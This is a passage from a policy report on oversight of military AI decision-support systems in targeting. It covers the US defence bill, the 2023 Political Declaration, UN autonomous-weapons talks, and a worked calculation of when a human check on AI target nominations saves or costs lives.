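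None of this was law in mid-November 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, a week after a vote to begin debate in the Senate failed. Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to the military action against Iran. On 17 November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers and little time left in the session.

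### International commitments

The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, covers decision support more directly than the American directive does. Its training clause applies to people who use military AI and those who approve its use. States should train them well enough to understand a system's limits, make judgments that fit the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". But the clause sets no standard for this training, so a state could give its officers a one-hour lecture and claim to have complied without showing that they catch more errors as a result.

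United Nations talks in Geneva address autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A provisional text from May 2025 would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) explains that the report contains elements for a future instrument but leaves the instrument's legal form open. Campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

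On 21 November, the convention's members agreed to spend two more years negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group may recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) called it a watered-down mandate. About 100 countries backed the move, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States' use of Maven and Israel's use of Gospel and Lavender have drawn most of the attention to decision support.

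Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not apply to decision support systems. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish the two by how errors lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack it at once, whereas a decision support system's mistake does harm only if a person acts on it. Decision support also affects more of the targeting cycle, including the preparation of target lists long before an attack. Blanchard and Bruun add that the distinction can be unclear in practice.

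Governments could include decision support in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach to it. Including it would use an established forum, but governments there have needed more than a decade to agree on even the present mandate, and a wider subject could slow the talks further. A separate process could concentrate on training, records and review, but it would need the support of the same governments.

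| Rule or proposal | Does it cover decision support? | What it means for reviewers | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No, according to its critics | Human judgment over weapons | In force since its 2023 update; a senior official wants changes |
| Pentagon principles of 2021 | Yes | Encourage oversight and monitoring | A memo, followed unevenly |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | Yes | Training against automation bias | A political commitment with no set standard |
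| UN weapons-convention talks | Not their subject | Draft clause on automation bias | Two more years of work; legal form open |
| House defence bill for 2027 | Yes | Reporting of AI incidents | Passed by the House only |
| Senator Kelly's provision | Depends on how the military applies it | Human authority over lethal force | Not law |

### When a check costs lives

Kahn argues against relying on a human in the loop partly because the extra step can add to the load on people who are already under stress and so cause accidents. She adds that armed forces have never made direct human control a general condition for using machines. Her argument is strong against a review that consists only of clicking "approve", which takes time and catches almost no errors, but weaker against a check that brings in new information.

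Even a good check may cost more lives than it saves. Suppose a headquarters believes that a launcher is about to fire on a base. A check takes five minutes, and during that time a real launcher has a 20 percent chance of firing first and killing five people. If the nomination is wrong, a strike would kill three civilians, and the check has an 80 percent chance of preventing it. With p as the probability that the nomination is right, the expected numbers of lives are:

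Lost through delay: p × 0.20 × 5 = p

Saved by the check: (1 − p) × 0.80 × 3 = 2.4 × (1 − p)

Checking loses as many lives as it saves, on average, when the probability p is about 0.71. If p is 77 percent because two independent sensors agree, checking loses an average of 0.77 lives and saves 0.55, so it is better to fire without checking. But if the display shows 77 percent because the software counted one image twice, the real probability is 15 percent, and checking loses 0.15 lives and saves about two. Commanders cannot tell whether a check is worth the delay unless they know how reliable the displayed probability is.

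The calculation treats all deaths alike and leaves out the legal duty to take feasible precautions. It also applies only to targets that are about to do harm. The case against delay is much weaker for fixed sites like the one at Minab, so a sensible rule would require more checking for such sites and allow faster decisions in self-defence.

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* accepts that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight while selecting targets at machine speed. It proposes that allies agree now on which judgments must remain human and use the same technology to improve oversight. That would mean using some of the time Maven saves to check the most doubtful nominations, even though this lowers the number of targets per hour.

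The Pentagon has taken a different approach to delay in approving counter-drone systems. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States* reprints a release about a memo that requires approval authorities to treat delays as an operational risk and to send a joint task force a written reason for every refusal. The memo covers permission to use the equipment and does not change the rules for operating it. The urgency is understandable for defences against drones. If commanders applied the same rule to target nominations, though, an officer with 72 seconds to decide would have to write a justification to reject a target but could approve it with a click.
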